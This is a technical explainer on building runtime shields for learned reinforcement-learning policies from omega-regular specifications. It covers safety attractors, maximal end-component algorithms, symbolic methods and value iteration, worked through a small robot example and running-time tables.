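# Omega-regular shields for learned reinforcement-learning policies: can end-component and parity-game algorithms make them computationally feasible?

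## What is a runtime shield, and what has to be computed to build one?

A runtime shield sits between a decision-making system and its environment and blocks or replaces any action that would break a formal specification (a rule precise enough for a computer to check). Most current work on shields concerns reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent tries actions, receives rewards and gradually learns to act in ways that earn more. Training produces a policy, which is a rule that picks an action or a probability distribution over actions in each state, and is now usually a neural network.

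Training alone does not guarantee that a policy will respect a given rule, because the policy may still choose unsafe actions even if designers penalise them during training (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025, *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*). A shield uses a separate model of the environment to work out which actions are compatible with the rule, and leaves the policy's network alone, however large it is. The guarantee therefore depends on how accurate the model is.

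Building a shield means analysing a graph. If the rule is that something bad must never happen, the analysis is simple and fast. But many rules also require that something good keeps happening, such as a robot returning to its charger or a server answering requests. The algorithms for these rules need more computation, and it is much less obvious that they run fast enough to shield large learned policies.

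### Where the idea came from

Könighofer and colleagues place shields within supervisory control theory, a framework from the 1980s in which a high-level controller disables some actions of the controllers below it. Shield synthesis under that name began with hardware. *Shield Synthesis* (Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues, 2015) considers chip designs that are too complex to verify completely but must be guaranteed to satisfy a few critical properties. Its example is a traffic-light controller where a highway crosses a farm road. The controller might respond to car sensors, pedestrian buttons, the time of day and the weather, but only three properties are critical: the two roads never have green together, both have red when an emergency vehicle approaches, and both have red for a moment whenever green passes from one road to the other. The researchers' tool built a shield for these properties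 in a fraction of a second, and the final circuit had 5 latches and 41 gates.

Bloem and colleagues asked for correctness and minimum interference. Correctness alone is easy to achieve but not enough, since a shield that held both lights on red forever would satisfy every property above and be useless. The shield also cannot stop the system when something goes wrong, as some earlier software monitors did, because a traffic light has to show something at every moment.

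In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) shielded a learning agent instead of a hardware design. They tried shields on robots in grid worlds, a simulated car, a water tank and the Atari game Seaquest. For the grid worlds, the car and the tank, computing the shield took two seconds or less on a desktop computer. The unshielded car was still crashing into walls at the end of its training, while the shielded car never crashed. These were small problems with safety rules only, so the timings are weak evidence about harder specifications, but the experiments showed that one can shield a neural network without knowing how it works internally.

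### The model of the environment

The standard model in reinforcement learning is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of a finite set of states, a starting state, a set of available actions in each state and, for each state and action, a probability distribution over the next state. The agent chooses the action, and the next state is drawn from the corresponding distribution. An MDP used for learning also has rewards, but a shield does not use them. A run is an infinite sequence of states and actions that is possible in the MDP.

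A small robot will serve as the running example. It has six states and nine state-action pairs:

| State | Action | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| hall, h | go to the door | d |
| hall, h | go to the workbench | w |
| door, d | push | c or h, probability 1/2 each |
| charger, c | leave | h |
| workbench, w | stay | w |
| workbench, w | return | h |
| workbench, w | take the ramp | r |
| ramp, r | continue | h with probability 0.9, x with probability 0.1 |
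| fallen, x | (none that helps) | x |

The specification is "never reach x, and visit c infinitely often", which means the robot must never fall and must keep returning to charge forever.

### Safety, liveness and omega-regular specifications

The robot's specification combines a safety property with a liveness property. The safety property, "never reach x", requires that nothing bad ever happens, and any violation shows up after finitely many steps. The liveness property, "visit c infinitely often", requires that something good happens eventually or repeatedly. No finite stretch of behaviour can prove that a run violates this second property, since the robot could still charge later.

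Adding a deadline turns a liveness property into a safety property. Könighofer and colleagues count "every request must be answered within five time units" as safety, because a missed deadline is a finite event. Adding deadlines sometimes removes the need to handle liveness at all, but it fails for the robot. Suppose the robot had to charge at least once every 20 steps. Each attempt at the door takes two steps, so the robot gets about ten pushes, and all ten fail with a probability of around one in a thousand. Over an infinite run, such a streak will happen sooner or later, so no policy can guarantee the deadline. Without a deadline, the robot can satisfy the property with probability 1.

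An omega-regular specification is a condition on infinite runs that an automaton with finitely many states can recognise. It can express safety, liveness or a combination of the two. The automaton reads the run one step at a time and accepts or rejects it according to what happens infinitely often. Engineers usually write the specification in linear temporal logic, which adds operators such as G ("always") and F ("eventually") to ordinary logic, and use a tool to translate it into an automaton. The robot's rule is G ¬x ∧ G F c, which means that the robot must never fall (x) and must be at the charger (c) infinitely often.

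Automata and games differ in how they express "what happens infinitely often". Three forms matter for the algorithms:

- A Büchi objective names a set of states and requires the run to visit that set infinitely often.
- A Streett objective has k pairs, each with a request and a grant. For every pair, if the request occurs infinitely often then so must the grant.
- A parity objective gives each state a number, its priority, and requires the highest priority that the run sees infinitely often to be even. The number of distinct priorities is d.

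In the robot example, c has priority 2 and every other state has priority 1. A run that charges infinitely often has priority 2 infinitely often, so it succeeds. A run that falls stays at x and has only priority 1 from then on, so it fails. In this model, a single Büchi objective on c therefore covers both halves of the specification, because the robot cannot leave x.

Deterministic parity automata recognise exactly the omega-regular languages, so a parity condition alone is enough to express any omega-regular specification. *Games on Graphs* (Bertrand, Bouyer-Decitre and colleagues, 2023) sets out this standard result. Determinism matters because the shield has to track the automaton while the system is running, and a deterministic automaton has exactly one possible state after each step.

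### Combining the model with the automaton

Sometimes the current state of the environment is not enough to tell whether an action is acceptable. In the water tank example from Alshiekh and colleagues, the tank holds up to 100 litres and must neither overflow nor run dry, and whenever the inflow valve opens or closes, it must keep its new setting for at least three seconds. How long ago the valve moved cannot be determined from the water level, so the specification automaton keeps track of that time.

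The remedy is to build the product, which is the graph produced by running the environment model and the specification automaton side by side. Each state of the product is a pair (s, q), where s is a state of the model and q is a state of the automaton. When the model moves from s to s′, the automaton reads the step and moves from q to q′, so the product moves to (s′, q′). The product state therefore includes all the history relevant to the specification. The product for the water tank has 602 states. The robot's rule depends only on the current state, so its product is just the original six states.

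A shield can also need memory because the state leaves out information that safety depends on. Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2026), in *Shielding for Higher-Order Safety*, study limits on speed, acceleration and jerk for systems whose states record only position. A car one metre from a wall is safe if it is parked but cannot avoid a crash if it is moving fast towards the wall, and its position is the same in both cases. They prove that a shield enforcing a limit on the k-th derivative of position needs, in general, to remember k successive states. In the worst case, each extra remembered state multiplies the size of the graph by the number of positions.

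### Computing the safety shield

Given the product, the safety half of the problem is to determine from which states the agent can avoid failure forever.

To answer it, one usually turns the MDP into a game graph, a directed graph in which each vertex belongs to either the agent or an adversarial environment, and its owner chooses the next edge. The conversion drops the probabilities and lets the environment pick any outcome that had a positive probability. Each state of the robot becomes an agent vertex and each of the nine state-action pairs becomes an environment vertex, which makes n = 15 vertices and m = 20 edges. The winning region, W, is the set of states from which the agent can satisfy the specification whatever the environment does.

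For safety, it is easier to compute the complement of W. Let F be the set of failure states. The environment's attractor to F is the set of vertices from which the environment can force the run into F, and it grows outward from F one layer at a time:

$$A_0 = F$$

$$A_{i+1} = A_i \cup \{\text{environment vertices with some edge into } A_i\} \cup \{\text{agent vertices with every edge into } A_i\}$$

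The computation ends when a layer adds no vertices. From any vertex in the attractor, the environment can force the play at least one layer closer to F at each step until it reaches F. Outside the attractor, every agent vertex has at least one edge that stays outside (otherwise it would have been added), and no environment vertex has an edge leading in. The agent can therefore stay outside forever, so W is exactly the set of vertices outside the attractor.

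The attractor can also be computed in time O(m), at most proportional to the number of edges. The algorithm works backwards and keeps a counter at each agent vertex for the number of its edges that already lead into the attractor. It adds the vertex when the counter reaches the vertex's total number of edges, so it needs to process each edge only once. Bertrand and colleagues give the full procedure.

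In the robot example, the attractor starts with x. The actions that can lead to x are the loop at x itself and "continue" on the ramp, so both of those environment vertices are added. State r has no other action, so it is added too. Taking the ramp from w leads to r, so that action is also added. Only one of w's three actions is now in the attractor, so w's counter stands at one out of three and the computation stops. The winning region contains h, d, c and w.

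The shield follows directly. In each state s of W, it allows

$$\text{allowed}(s) = \{a : \text{every possible outcome of } a \text{ in } s \text{ lies in } W\}$$

For the robot, this forbids only the move from w to r. All other moves are still allowed, including the walk to the workbench. The shield has to intervene at w, one move before the ramp, because once the robot is on the ramp it has no choices left and whether it falls depends on chance.

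For the water tank, the same computation finds margins that a designer would otherwise have to work out by hand. The shield will not let the valve open when the level is above 93 litres, because the valve must then stay open for three seconds. If water enters at the maximum rate of 2 litres a second and none leaves, the tank gains 6 litres before the valve can close. The shield also keeps a margin when the level is low, because a closed valve cannot reopen for three seconds, and up to 1 litre a second can drain away in that time. A tank that starts at 4 litres would still hold at least 1 litre.

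This shield also interferes as little as possible. Cano and colleagues state the general principle for strategies that permit a set of actions at each point. A winning strategy is maximally permissive if it allows every behaviour that any winning strategy allows, and the resulting shield disables an action only when allowing it would make safety impossible to guarantee. For safety, such a strategy exists whenever the agent can win, and the formula above gives it. Any action that might lead out of W lets the environment force failure, so every correct shield must forbid it. Any other action leaves the agent with a safe continuation.

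Treating chance as an adversary makes no difference when safety must hold with probability 1. If an adversary can force the robot to x, it can do so through a finite sequence of outcomes that each have positive probability, so chance will also produce that sequence with positive probability. The two treatments differ only if some risk is acceptable. Könighofer and colleagues also describe probabilistic shields, which allow an action if the probability of later failure, assuming the safest possible behaviour afterwards, is no higher than a chosen threshold. With a threshold of 0.1, the robot may take the ramp repeatedly, because the shield evaluates each action separately and does not add up earlier risks. After seven trips, the probability that the robot has fallen is about 0.52 (1 − 0.9⁷). Könighofer and colleagues acknowledge this weakness, and shorter horizons or lower thresholds can reduce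 it, but a system that needs a guarantee over infinite runs is better off requiring safety with probability 1.

### Before the policy or after it

A shield can act before or after the policy chooses an action. A pre-shield gives the policy a list of allowed actions to choose from. A post-shield checks the policy's choice against that list and substitutes an allowed action if the choice is not on it. Both use the same computation and the same table.

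The resulting behaviour can differ quite a lot, though. Suppose that at the workbench the robot's policy gives probability 0.2 to staying, 0.1 to returning and 0.7 to the ramp. A pre-shield removes the ramp and rescales the rest, so the robot stays with probability 2/3 and returns with probability 1/3. A post-shield whose substitute action is "return" replaces every attempt at the ramp with a return, so the robot stays with probability 0.2 and returns with probability 0.8. Both results are safe, but the pre-shield preserves the policy's relative probabilities for the safe actions, while the post-shield's result depends heavily on the choice of substitute.

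Alshiekh and colleagues suggest having the policy output a ranking of actions and the shield choose the highest-ranked safe one. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) lists other options: a fixed harmless action such as braking, the action with the lowest risk, or the safe action to which the learner assigns the highest value.

A pre-shield is simple to add when the learning algorithm accepts a mask of forbidden actions, and several popular algorithms have versions that do. A post-shield requires no change to the policy, so it suits a network that has already finished training. If a post-shield is active during training, the reward must be credited either to the action the policy proposed or to the one the shield executed. Könighofer and colleagues recommend crediting the executed action, since otherwise the learner associates rewards with actions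 that never took place. With either kind of shield, a fixed shield and an MDP together behave like another MDP, so learning algorithms that converge on ordinary MDPs still converge, provided they can observe the shield's state where it matters.

### What the safety shield lets through

Suppose a policy sends the robot to the workbench w and keeps it there forever, perhaps because it is rewarded for finished work. Staying at w keeps the robot inside the winning region, so the safety shield never intervenes. The robot never falls, but it also never charges.

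Watching for longer doesn't help, because even after a million steps at the workbench the robot could still go back to the hall and start trying the door, so the liveness half of the specification remains satisfiable. Removing "stay" from the list would be too strict, because staying for a while is harmless and may be the whole point of the robot. A shield that permits ten stays in a row is correct, as is one that permits eleven or a thousand, and there is no largest correct limit. This is why liveness generally has no maximally permissive strategy like the one used in safety shields. Anand, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Follow the STARs*, give this as one reason why shields for finished policies have mostly covered only safety, and enforcing liveness takes a different kind of shield.

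Another problem is that treating chance as an adversary, though harmless for safety, is too pessimistic for the full specification. An adversary would send the robot back to the hall after every push at the door. The robot would never reach the charger, so the game's winning region is empty. Under the actual probabilities, n pushes in a row all fail with probability 1/2ⁿ, so a robot that keeps trying will charge infinitely often with probability 1 from any of h, d, c and w.

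Anand and colleagues distinguish sure winning, where every run the strategy permits satisfies the specification, from almost-sure winning, where a run satisfies it with probability 1. Computing the sure-winning region requires solving a Büchi, Streett or parity game against an adversary. In an MDP, computing the almost-sure-winning region relies on end components, which are, roughly, parts of the model where the agent can stay forever and keep moving between all the states. The choice between the two regions depends partly on what one is willing to assume, and it affects which algorithm is needed and how long it takes.

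### Three separate costs

Pranger and Könighofer divide shielding into an offline phase, which computes the shield, and an online phase, which applies it. In TempestPy, their library for adding shields to standard reinforcement-learning code, the offline phase runs once before training and stores a risk value for every state and action. Feasibility is easier to judge if the offline phase is split further, which leaves three computational requirements.

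Published running times for solving a graph are functions of n and m and, for the richer objectives, of k and d. The attractor computation for safety takes O(m) time, and Büchi, Streett and parity objectives take longer. The graph must be solved once for each model and specification, and again whenever either changes.

The n in those formulas is the number of states in the product, which can be as large as the number of model states times the number of automaton states. Even a linear-time algorithm is no help if the graph does not fit in memory. Könighofer and colleagues report that state-of-the-art methods handle environments with billions of states, but that real applications may demand far more. The usual remedy is to leave out of the model whatever is irrelevant to the specification, such as the temperature around a delivery drone that only has to avoid buildings. The size of the policy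 network does not affect the computation, so a network with a billion parameters and a lookup table need the same shield if they act in the same environment under the same rule.

The remaining computation happens at every decision. The system has to identify the current state of the product, find the allowed actions, and then either mask the disallowed ones or replace the policy's choice if it is disallowed. A per-state shield stores the allowed actions for each state of the product, so finding them is a table lookup. For the robot, the whole table has nine entries. Identifying the state can be harder. In the Seaquest experiment of Alshiekh and colleagues, the learner received only images of the screen, but the shield got the submarine's depth, its oxygen level and the number of divers on board directly from the simulator. A robot with only a camera would have to extract such information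 from the image before it could look up the allowed actions.

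## How are end components found, and how fast?

When chance decides what happens at the door, whether the robot can keep charging forever depends on the end components of its MDP. Bansal and Singh (2025), in *INTERLEAVE*, define an end component as a non-empty set of states T together with, for each state in T, a non-empty set of retained actions. Two conditions must hold:

- Closure: every possible outcome of a retained action in T is again in T.
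- Connection: retained actions provide a path from every state of T to every other.

The robot's model has several end components. One is the workbench with "stay" as its only action. Another is the hall and the workbench, with the two actions that move between them. The hall, the door and the charger also form one. The fallen state x is one too, because its loop keeps the robot there.

If two end components share a state, their union is also an end component, because the agent can stay inside them and move between them through the shared state. Every state therefore belongs to at most one maximal end component (MEC), so there are never more MECs than states. For example, if a hall connects to 20 rooms, the hall and any one or more of the rooms form an end component. That gives more than a million end components but only one MEC.

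### Every run settles in an end component

A shield relies on the fact that, under any policy for an MDP, the states and actions that occur infinitely often in a run form an end component with probability 1.

To prove it, let T be the set of states that the run visits infinitely often, and for each state in T, keep the actions that the run takes there infinitely often. T is not empty because the MDP is finite. Each state in T has finitely many actions, so the run takes at least one of them there infinitely often.

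For closure, suppose the run takes action a in state s infinitely often, and a leads from s to t with probability p > 0. From any given step on, the probability that the next N uses of a in s all miss t is at most (1 − p)ᴺ. This tends to 0 as N grows, so the probability that all later uses miss t is 0. The misses could start at only countably many steps, and a countable union of events of probability 0 has probability 0. So with probability 1, the run visits t infinitely often, and t is in T.

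To show that the end component is connected, we use the fact that the run uses each state or action outside it only finitely many times. After some point, the run therefore uses only states in T and retained actions. It still visits every state of T infinitely often, so it travels from any state of T to any other along a path of the kind the definition requires.

The proof assumes nothing about the policy, which can be a neural network of any size with any amount of memory. Every run of the robot therefore eventually settles in one of a few end components. The run satisfies the specification if that end component contains the charger, and fails if it settles at the workbench alone, in the hall and workbench, or at x.

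### Trying every action visits every state

A shield also needs a way to make a run succeed. If an agent in an end component uses only retained actions, and always chooses each of them with probability at least some fixed ε > 0, then with probability 1 it visits every state of the component infinitely often.

Let the component have N states, and let p be the smallest positive probability of any outcome of a retained action. From any state there is a path of at most N steps to a chosen target t. At each step, the agent picks the right action with probability at least ε, and chance delivers the right outcome with probability at least p. Whatever has happened so far, the agent therefore reaches t within the next N steps with probability at least

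$$q = (\varepsilon p)^N$$

If the agent misses t, closure keeps it in the component, so it gets another attempt. The probability of missing t in j successive blocks of N steps is at most (1 − q)ʲ, which tends to 0 as j grows. The agent therefore reaches t with probability 1, and the same argument applies after each visit.

The probability has to stay fixed over time. Suppose the robot's policy returns to the hall with probability 1/2 on its first step at the workbench, 1/4 on the second, 1/8 on the third and so on, and otherwise stays. Both actions always have positive probability, but the robot stays at the workbench forever with probability about 0.29.

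The guarantee also gives little information about waiting times. If the robot chooses uniformly among the retained actions in {h, d, c, w}, it charges once every 11 steps on average. If the policy strongly favors the workbench and gives "go to the door" and "return" only the minimum probability of 0.01 each, the robot still charges infinitely often, but the average gap grows to about 20,000 steps. In a large component with small probabilities, the gap can be far too long for the guarantee to be useful.

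### The basic algorithm

The search for MECs starts with strongly connected components (SCCs), which are maximal sets of vertices in a directed graph in which every vertex can reach every other. A depth-first search finds all SCCs in time O(m + n). Every end component lies inside a single SCC, but an SCC is not always an end component, because chance may carry the agent out of it.

The basic algorithm repeats three steps until nothing changes:

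1. Find the SCCs of the remaining graph.
2. Delete every action that can lead out of its SCC.
3. Delete every state that has no actions left and every action that can lead to a deleted state.

In the robot example, the first round finds two SCCs, {h, d, c, w, r} and {x}. The ramp state r belongs with the others because "continue" usually leads back to the hall. But "continue" can also lead to x, so the algorithm deletes that action. This leaves r with no actions, so the algorithm deletes r too, along with the workbench action "take the ramp", which leads to r. The second round finds {h, d, c, w} and {x}. No remaining action can leave either set, so these are the two MECs.

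The deletions are safe because an action that can leave its SCC can lead to a state with no way back, so no end component can contain it. The pieces that remain at the end are closed and connected, and they are maximal because the algorithm never deletes any part of an end component.

The result depends only on which outcomes are possible, not on the probabilities 0.9 and 0.1. The designer therefore does not have to estimate probabilities accurately, but leaving a rare outcome out of the model can change the result.

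### From MECs to the winning region

For a Büchi objective, a MEC is winning if it contains a target state, since the agent can then visit that state infinitely often. For the robot, {h, d, c, w} is winning and {x} is not. Streett objectives can require a search for smaller end components inside a MEC.

The remaining step is to find the states from which the agent can reach a winning MEC with probability 1. *Near-Linear Time Algorithms for Streett Objectives in Graphs and MDPs* (Chatterjee, Dvořák and colleagues, 2019) gives an O(m) time bound for this step once the MECs are known. One method merges each MEC into a single state and drops the actions that stay inside it. No run can then circulate forever, because that would require an end component that the decomposition missed. Every run therefore ends either in a winning MEC or in a dead end, meaning a losing MEC with no way out. The losing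 states are those from which the run has a positive probability of reaching a dead end whatever the agent does. They form the same attractor that the safety shield used, with chance in place of the adversary.

In the robot's merged graph, x is the only dead end, and its attractor adds r, so the almost-sure-winning region is {h, d, c, w}. This is the same as the safe region only because the robot can get back to the charger from every safe state. If the workbench door locked behind the robot, w would still be safe but no longer winning.

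### Why the basic algorithm can be slow

As in the robot's game graph, n counts the states and state-action pairs together, but here chance chooses the outcomes. Each round of the basic algorithm takes O(m) time and deletes at least one action, so the algorithm runs for at most n rounds and takes O(nm) time in total.

The number of rounds can be that large. One example is a corridor of cells numbered from 0 to k, where cell 0 is a pit with no way out. In every other cell the agent can wait or hop. A hop lands one cell to the left or right with equal probability, except that from the last cell it always goes left. In the first round, cells 1 to k form one SCC, and the algorithm deletes only the hop from cell 1, which can land in the pit. Cell 1 remains because it still has its "wait" action, but the agent can no longer leave it. In the second round, the algorithm deletes the hop from cell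 2, because it can land in cell 1, which now has no way back. The algorithm deletes one hop per round in this way for k rounds. With 100,000 cells, it makes about five billion cell visits before only the "wait" actions are left.

Nearly all of that work is repetition, because each round rescans a long stretch of corridor that has barely changed. The faster algorithms avoid this rescanning in different ways.

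### Searching only where something changed

The faster algorithms start from bottom components, which are SCCs that no edge leaves. Every bottom component is a MEC. The algorithms output it and remove it together with its attractor for chance, which contains no other MEC. They then look for new bottom components in what is left. In the robot example, they first output x and remove x, "continue", r and "take the ramp". Then they output {h, d, c, w}.

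A component can only become a bottom component if one of its vertices has lost an outgoing edge. So the algorithm can start one search at each vertex that has lost an edge since the last full scan, instead of scanning the whole graph. It advances the searches in lockstep, one edge at a time, and stops when one of them has nothing left to explore. That search has found a smallest new bottom component. If there are fewer than √m searches, finding the component takes at most √m steps for each of its edges. Those edges are then permanently removed from the graph, so all such searches together take at most m√m steps. If √m or more vertices have lost edges, the algorithm does a full scan in O(m) time and clears its list of these vertices. At least √m edges have been removed since the previous full scan, so this happens at most √m times. The total time is O(m^1.5). In the corridor, only one search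 runs after each removal, and it ends almost at once.

The m^1.5 bound is good for sparse graphs. For dense ones, Chatterjee and Henzinger obtained O(n²) in *An O(n^2) Time Algorithm for Alternating Büchi Games* (2011), using hierarchical graph decomposition. The algorithm looks for a bottom component first among vertices with at most 2 outgoing edges, then 4, then 8 and so on, treating any vertex over the current limit as a possible exit. At limit 2ⁱ, it examines at most n · 2ⁱ edges. If it finds a component that it missed at the previous limit, the component must contain a vertex with more than 2ⁱ⁻¹ outgoing edges. All of that vertex's edges lead to vertices inside the component, so the component has more than 2ⁱ⁻¹ vertices. The number of edges examined, including those at earlier limits, is therefore proportional to n for each vertex removed. Since the algorithm removes each vertex only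 once, the total is O(n²).

Together, the two methods give a running time of O(min(n², m^1.5)). The n² bound is smaller when m exceeds n^(4/3), which in a graph with a million vertices means more than 100 edges per vertex on average. Models for shields usually have only a few outcomes per action, so m^1.5 is normally the smaller bound. Chatterjee and Henzinger suggest that using two or three levels of the hierarchy could still speed up the search in practice if each vertex has a large constant number of edges.

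### Near-linear time

Chatterjee and colleagues went further by using a data structure that maintains a graph's SCCs as edges are deleted. Its expected total time over all deletions is O(m log⁴ n), and a query takes constant time to check whether two vertices are in the same SCC. The MEC algorithm still removes bottom components and their attractors, but after each removal the data structure supplies the new bottom components directly.

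When an SCC splits, the algorithm must check which of the new SCCs have outgoing edges. It inspects the edges of every piece except the largest. This also finds any edge that leaves the largest piece, because the other end of that edge is in a smaller piece. Each smaller piece has at most half the vertices of the SCC that split, so a vertex can be in a smaller piece at most log n times. These checks therefore add only O(m log n) to the running time.

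The MEC decomposition takes near-linear expected time in total, m times a power of log n. Any algorithm has to read the graph, so only the logarithmic factors could be improved. The algorithm makes random choices, and its time bound holds only if the order of deletions does not depend on them. To ensure this, it sorts new SCCs by vertex number before processing them.

Near-linear time is less of an advantage at realistic sizes than it sounds. The table below converts each bound into a running time, assuming hidden constants of 1, base-2 logarithms, two edges per vertex and a billion steps per second. These are worst-case estimates, so actual times could be much shorter, or longer if the constants are larger.

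| Method | Bound | 1 million vertices | 1 billion vertices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety attractor, for comparison | m | 2 milliseconds | 2 seconds |
| Basic MEC algorithm | nm | 33 minutes | 63 years |
| Lockstep search or hierarchy | min(n², m^1.5) | 3 seconds | 25 hours |
| Dynamic data structure | m log⁴ n | 5 minutes | 18 days |

On these assumptions, log⁴ n is larger than √m until the graph has about ten trillion edges. That is far too many to fit in an ordinary server's memory, so lockstep search has the better bound for any graph that someone is likely to store explicitly. Either method makes MEC decomposition practical for graphs with millions of vertices.

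### Updating the decomposition when actions disappear

A robot can lose an action after its shield is built if a motor fails or an operator bans a manoeuvre. Chatterjee and colleagues also show how to update the MECs in such cases without recomputing them from scratch.

Their algorithm keeps a reduced graph that contains only the edges inside MECs. In that graph, the SCCs with at least one edge are exactly the MECs. When the agent loses an edge from u to v, the algorithm proceeds as follows:

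1. It checks whether u and v are in the same MEC. If not, no MEC has changed and it stops.
2. Otherwise, it deletes the edge. If the SCC stays in one piece, it stops.
3. If the SCC splits, it inspects the edges of all pieces except the largest and deletes the edges between pieces.
4. If chance can lead out of a piece, it removes the vertices where this can happen, along with their attractor, and repeats the procedure on whatever splits off.

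Suppose the robot's "return" action at the workbench stops working. The robot can still get to the workbench but can no longer go straight back, so {h, d, c, w} splits. The action "go to the workbench" now leads out of {h, d, c}, so the algorithm removes it, leaving the MECs {h, d, c} and {w}. The workbench has no charger and its only remaining exit is the ramp, so w is no longer in the winning region. A shield that requires success with probability 1 must now stop the robot from going to the workbench, which was harmless before the fault.

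The expected total time for any number of deletions is near-linear in m, about the same as for a single decomposition, so updates take little computation for a shield that starts permissive and becomes stricter over time. The algorithm needs O(m + n) memory. It handles only the removal of the agent's actions. If an action is added or a new outcome of an action is discovered, the update needs a different method or a fresh computation.

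### Symbolic algorithms

All the algorithms so far store the vertices one by one. Symbolic algorithms instead store sets of states as binary decision diagrams. Each state is numbered in binary, so a set of states is a yes-or-no function of the bits. The diagram represents this function as a flow chart that tests one bit at a time and merges identical parts. If one bit records whether the robot is carrying a box, a single test describes the set of all states in which it is carrying one, even if the model has 2⁴⁰ states.

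The algorithm works on each of these sets as a whole. Each operation forms a union or an intersection, or finds all the predecessors or successors of a set. Researchers measure symbolic running time by counting these operations. The count is a rough measure because the same operation is fast on a compact diagram but can be very slow on a large one, and some sets have no compact diagram.

Symbolic algorithms work on sets of states, so they don't find SCCs by depth-first search, which visits states one at a time. They pick a state v and compute the set F of states reachable from v. The states in F that can also reach v form the SCC of v. They then search the rest of F and the states outside F separately.

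The symbolic version of the basic MEC algorithm, which Bansal and Singh call BASIC, finds all the SCCs in this way, deletes the actions that can leave them, and repeats. It needs O(n²) symbolic operations, while LOCKSTEP needs only O(n√m). *Leveraging the Power of Graph Algorithms* (Svozil, 2021) describes the first symbolic algorithm to improve on the quadratic bound, which dated from the 1990s. This algorithm takes about n^1.5 operations but has to hold more sets in memory at once.

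INTERLEAVE, the algorithm of Bansal and Singh, has the same O(n²) bound as BASIC but avoids some unnecessary work. An action that starts outside F and can lead into F cannot belong to any end component, because no path leads back out of F. INTERLEAVE deletes such actions immediately, while BASIC keeps them until it has found all the SCCs.

The two algorithms differ on the robot example if both start from x. The only state reachable from x is x, so F = {x}, and the other five states are outside. BASIC computes their SCC, {h, d, c, w, r}, deletes "continue" because that action can leave the SCC, and computes SCCs again. INTERLEAVE deletes "continue", r and "take the ramp" before it computes any SCC among the five states. The first SCC it then finds is {h, d, c, w}, which is already a MEC.

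Bansal and Singh tested INTERLEAVE on 368 models from the Quantitative Verification Benchmark Set, a standard collection for tools that check probabilistic systems. They left out 11 others because Storm, the model checker in which they implemented the algorithm, did not support them. All three algorithms ran in Storm with the same decision-diagram library and a time limit of four minutes per model.

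| Algorithm | Bound on symbolic operations | Models solved, out of 368 | Average speedup of INTERLEAVE |
|---|---|---|---|
| INTERLEAVE | O(n²) | 168 | – |
| BASIC | O(n²) | 149 | 3.81 times, on 149 models |
| LOCKSTEP | O(n√m) | 128 | 6.41 times, on 128 models |

INTERLEAVE solved every model that either competitor solved, plus 19 that neither did. It also used less memory on almost all models. The average speedups are means over individual models, so a few very large speedups could account for much of each average. INTERLEAVE was slower than BASIC on 24 models.

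LOCKSTEP has the best worst-case bound of the three and solved the fewest models. An earlier evaluation likewise found BASIC faster in practice than newer algorithms with better bounds. These results are fairly strong evidence that worst-case bounds are a poor guide to choosing a symbolic algorithm for a shield. Bansal and Singh did not test Svozil's algorithm, so it is unclear whether its better bound helps in practice.

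The experiment is less encouraging about feasibility, because none of the three algorithms solved any of the other 200 models within four minutes. That is a short limit for a computation that a shield needs only once, and the algorithms would presumably solve some of those models with more time. But the product that a shield has to decompose can be several times larger than the published benchmark model.

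### When success is not certain

Sometimes no policy can satisfy the specification with probability 1, or the designer is willing to accept some risk. The shield then needs the highest probability of success that the agent can achieve from each state.

The highest probability of satisfying the specification equals the highest probability of reaching a winning MEC. No policy can do better, because every run settles in an end component and fails if that component is losing. The agent can achieve this probability by maximising its chance of reaching a winning MEC and, once inside, continuing to try every retained action. The question about infinite behaviour therefore reduces to one about reaching a set of states.

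A linear program can answer it. This is an optimisation problem with a linear objective and linear constraints. Let v(s) be the best probability of success from state s, and P(t | s, a) the probability that action a in state s leads to t. The program is

$$\text{minimise } \sum_s v(s)$$

$$\text{subject to } v(s) \ge \sum_t P(t \mid s,a)\, v(t) \text{ for every state } s \text{ and action } a$$

with v(s) = 1 in every winning MEC and v(s) ≥ 0 everywhere else. The constraints make v(s) at least as large as the value of every action in s, and the minimisation prevents it from being any larger than necessary.

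For the robot, v is 1 at h, d, c and w. At x the only constraint is v(x) ≥ v(x), which any value satisfies, so minimising gives v(x) = 0. At the ramp, v(r) = 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. A shield that requires a success probability of at least 0.95 forbids the ramp, and one that requires 0.9 allows it. As with the probabilistic safety shields, judging each action separately lets the risks add up over repeated trips. The values alone do not enforce liveness either, since the robot can stay at the workbench forever with the value still at 1.

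### Linear programming or value iteration

*The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News* (Kalai, 2026) describes a strongly polynomial algorithm for linear programming that OpenAI published in November 2026. *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* (Huiberts) explains that the bounds for older polynomial-time methods depend on the number of variables, the number of constraints and L, the number of bits needed to write down the data. More digits in the input make each arithmetic operation slower and can also increase the number of operations. A strongly polynomial algorithm has a bound on the number of operations that does not depend on L.

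The number of arithmetic operations needed to find the exact success probabilities for a quantitative shield is therefore polynomial in the number of states and actions alone, and no longer depends on how many digits the transition probabilities have. Shields that require success with probability 1 do not benefit, because they can be computed from the transition graph alone.

The new bound probably has little practical effect. Designers usually estimate probabilities from data or write them as short decimals, so L rarely made the program hard to solve. The difficulty comes from the number of states, because the program has one variable per state and one constraint per state-action pair, and the new bound still grows with both.

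The usual alternative is value iteration, which starts with v = 1 in the winning MECs and 0 elsewhere, and repeatedly replaces the value of every other state with that of its best action. Each sweep takes O(m) time and the method stores only one or two numbers per state besides the model, so it can handle graphs too large for a general linear-programming solver. However, it may need many sweeps, and the values can change very little per sweep while they are still far from correct. Suppose a state's only action succeeds with probability 0.0000005, fails for good with the same probability, and otherwise changes nothing. The true value is 1/2. The first sweep raises the estimate from 0 to 0.0000005, so a program that stops when values change by less than a millionth would stop there, with an error of almost 1/2.

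Interval iteration guards against this by computing a second sequence of estimates that starts at 1 and decreases. The true value always lies between the two sequences, so the gap between them bounds the error. But the upper sequence can get stuck in an end component. With the robot's "return" action broken, its best option at the workbench is the ramp, which succeeds with probability 0.9. The upper estimate for w stays at 1, however, because "stay" always appears to be worth as much as w itself. Merging each MEC into one state and dropping its internal actions lets both sequences converge to 0.9. A shield that uses value iteration instead of linear programming therefore still needs the MEC decomposition to get a reliable error bound.

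Solving a linear program exactly is most useful for a small model in which a success probability lies very close to the shield's threshold, or in which value iteration would need millions of sweeps. For larger models, value iteration with error bounds is more practical.

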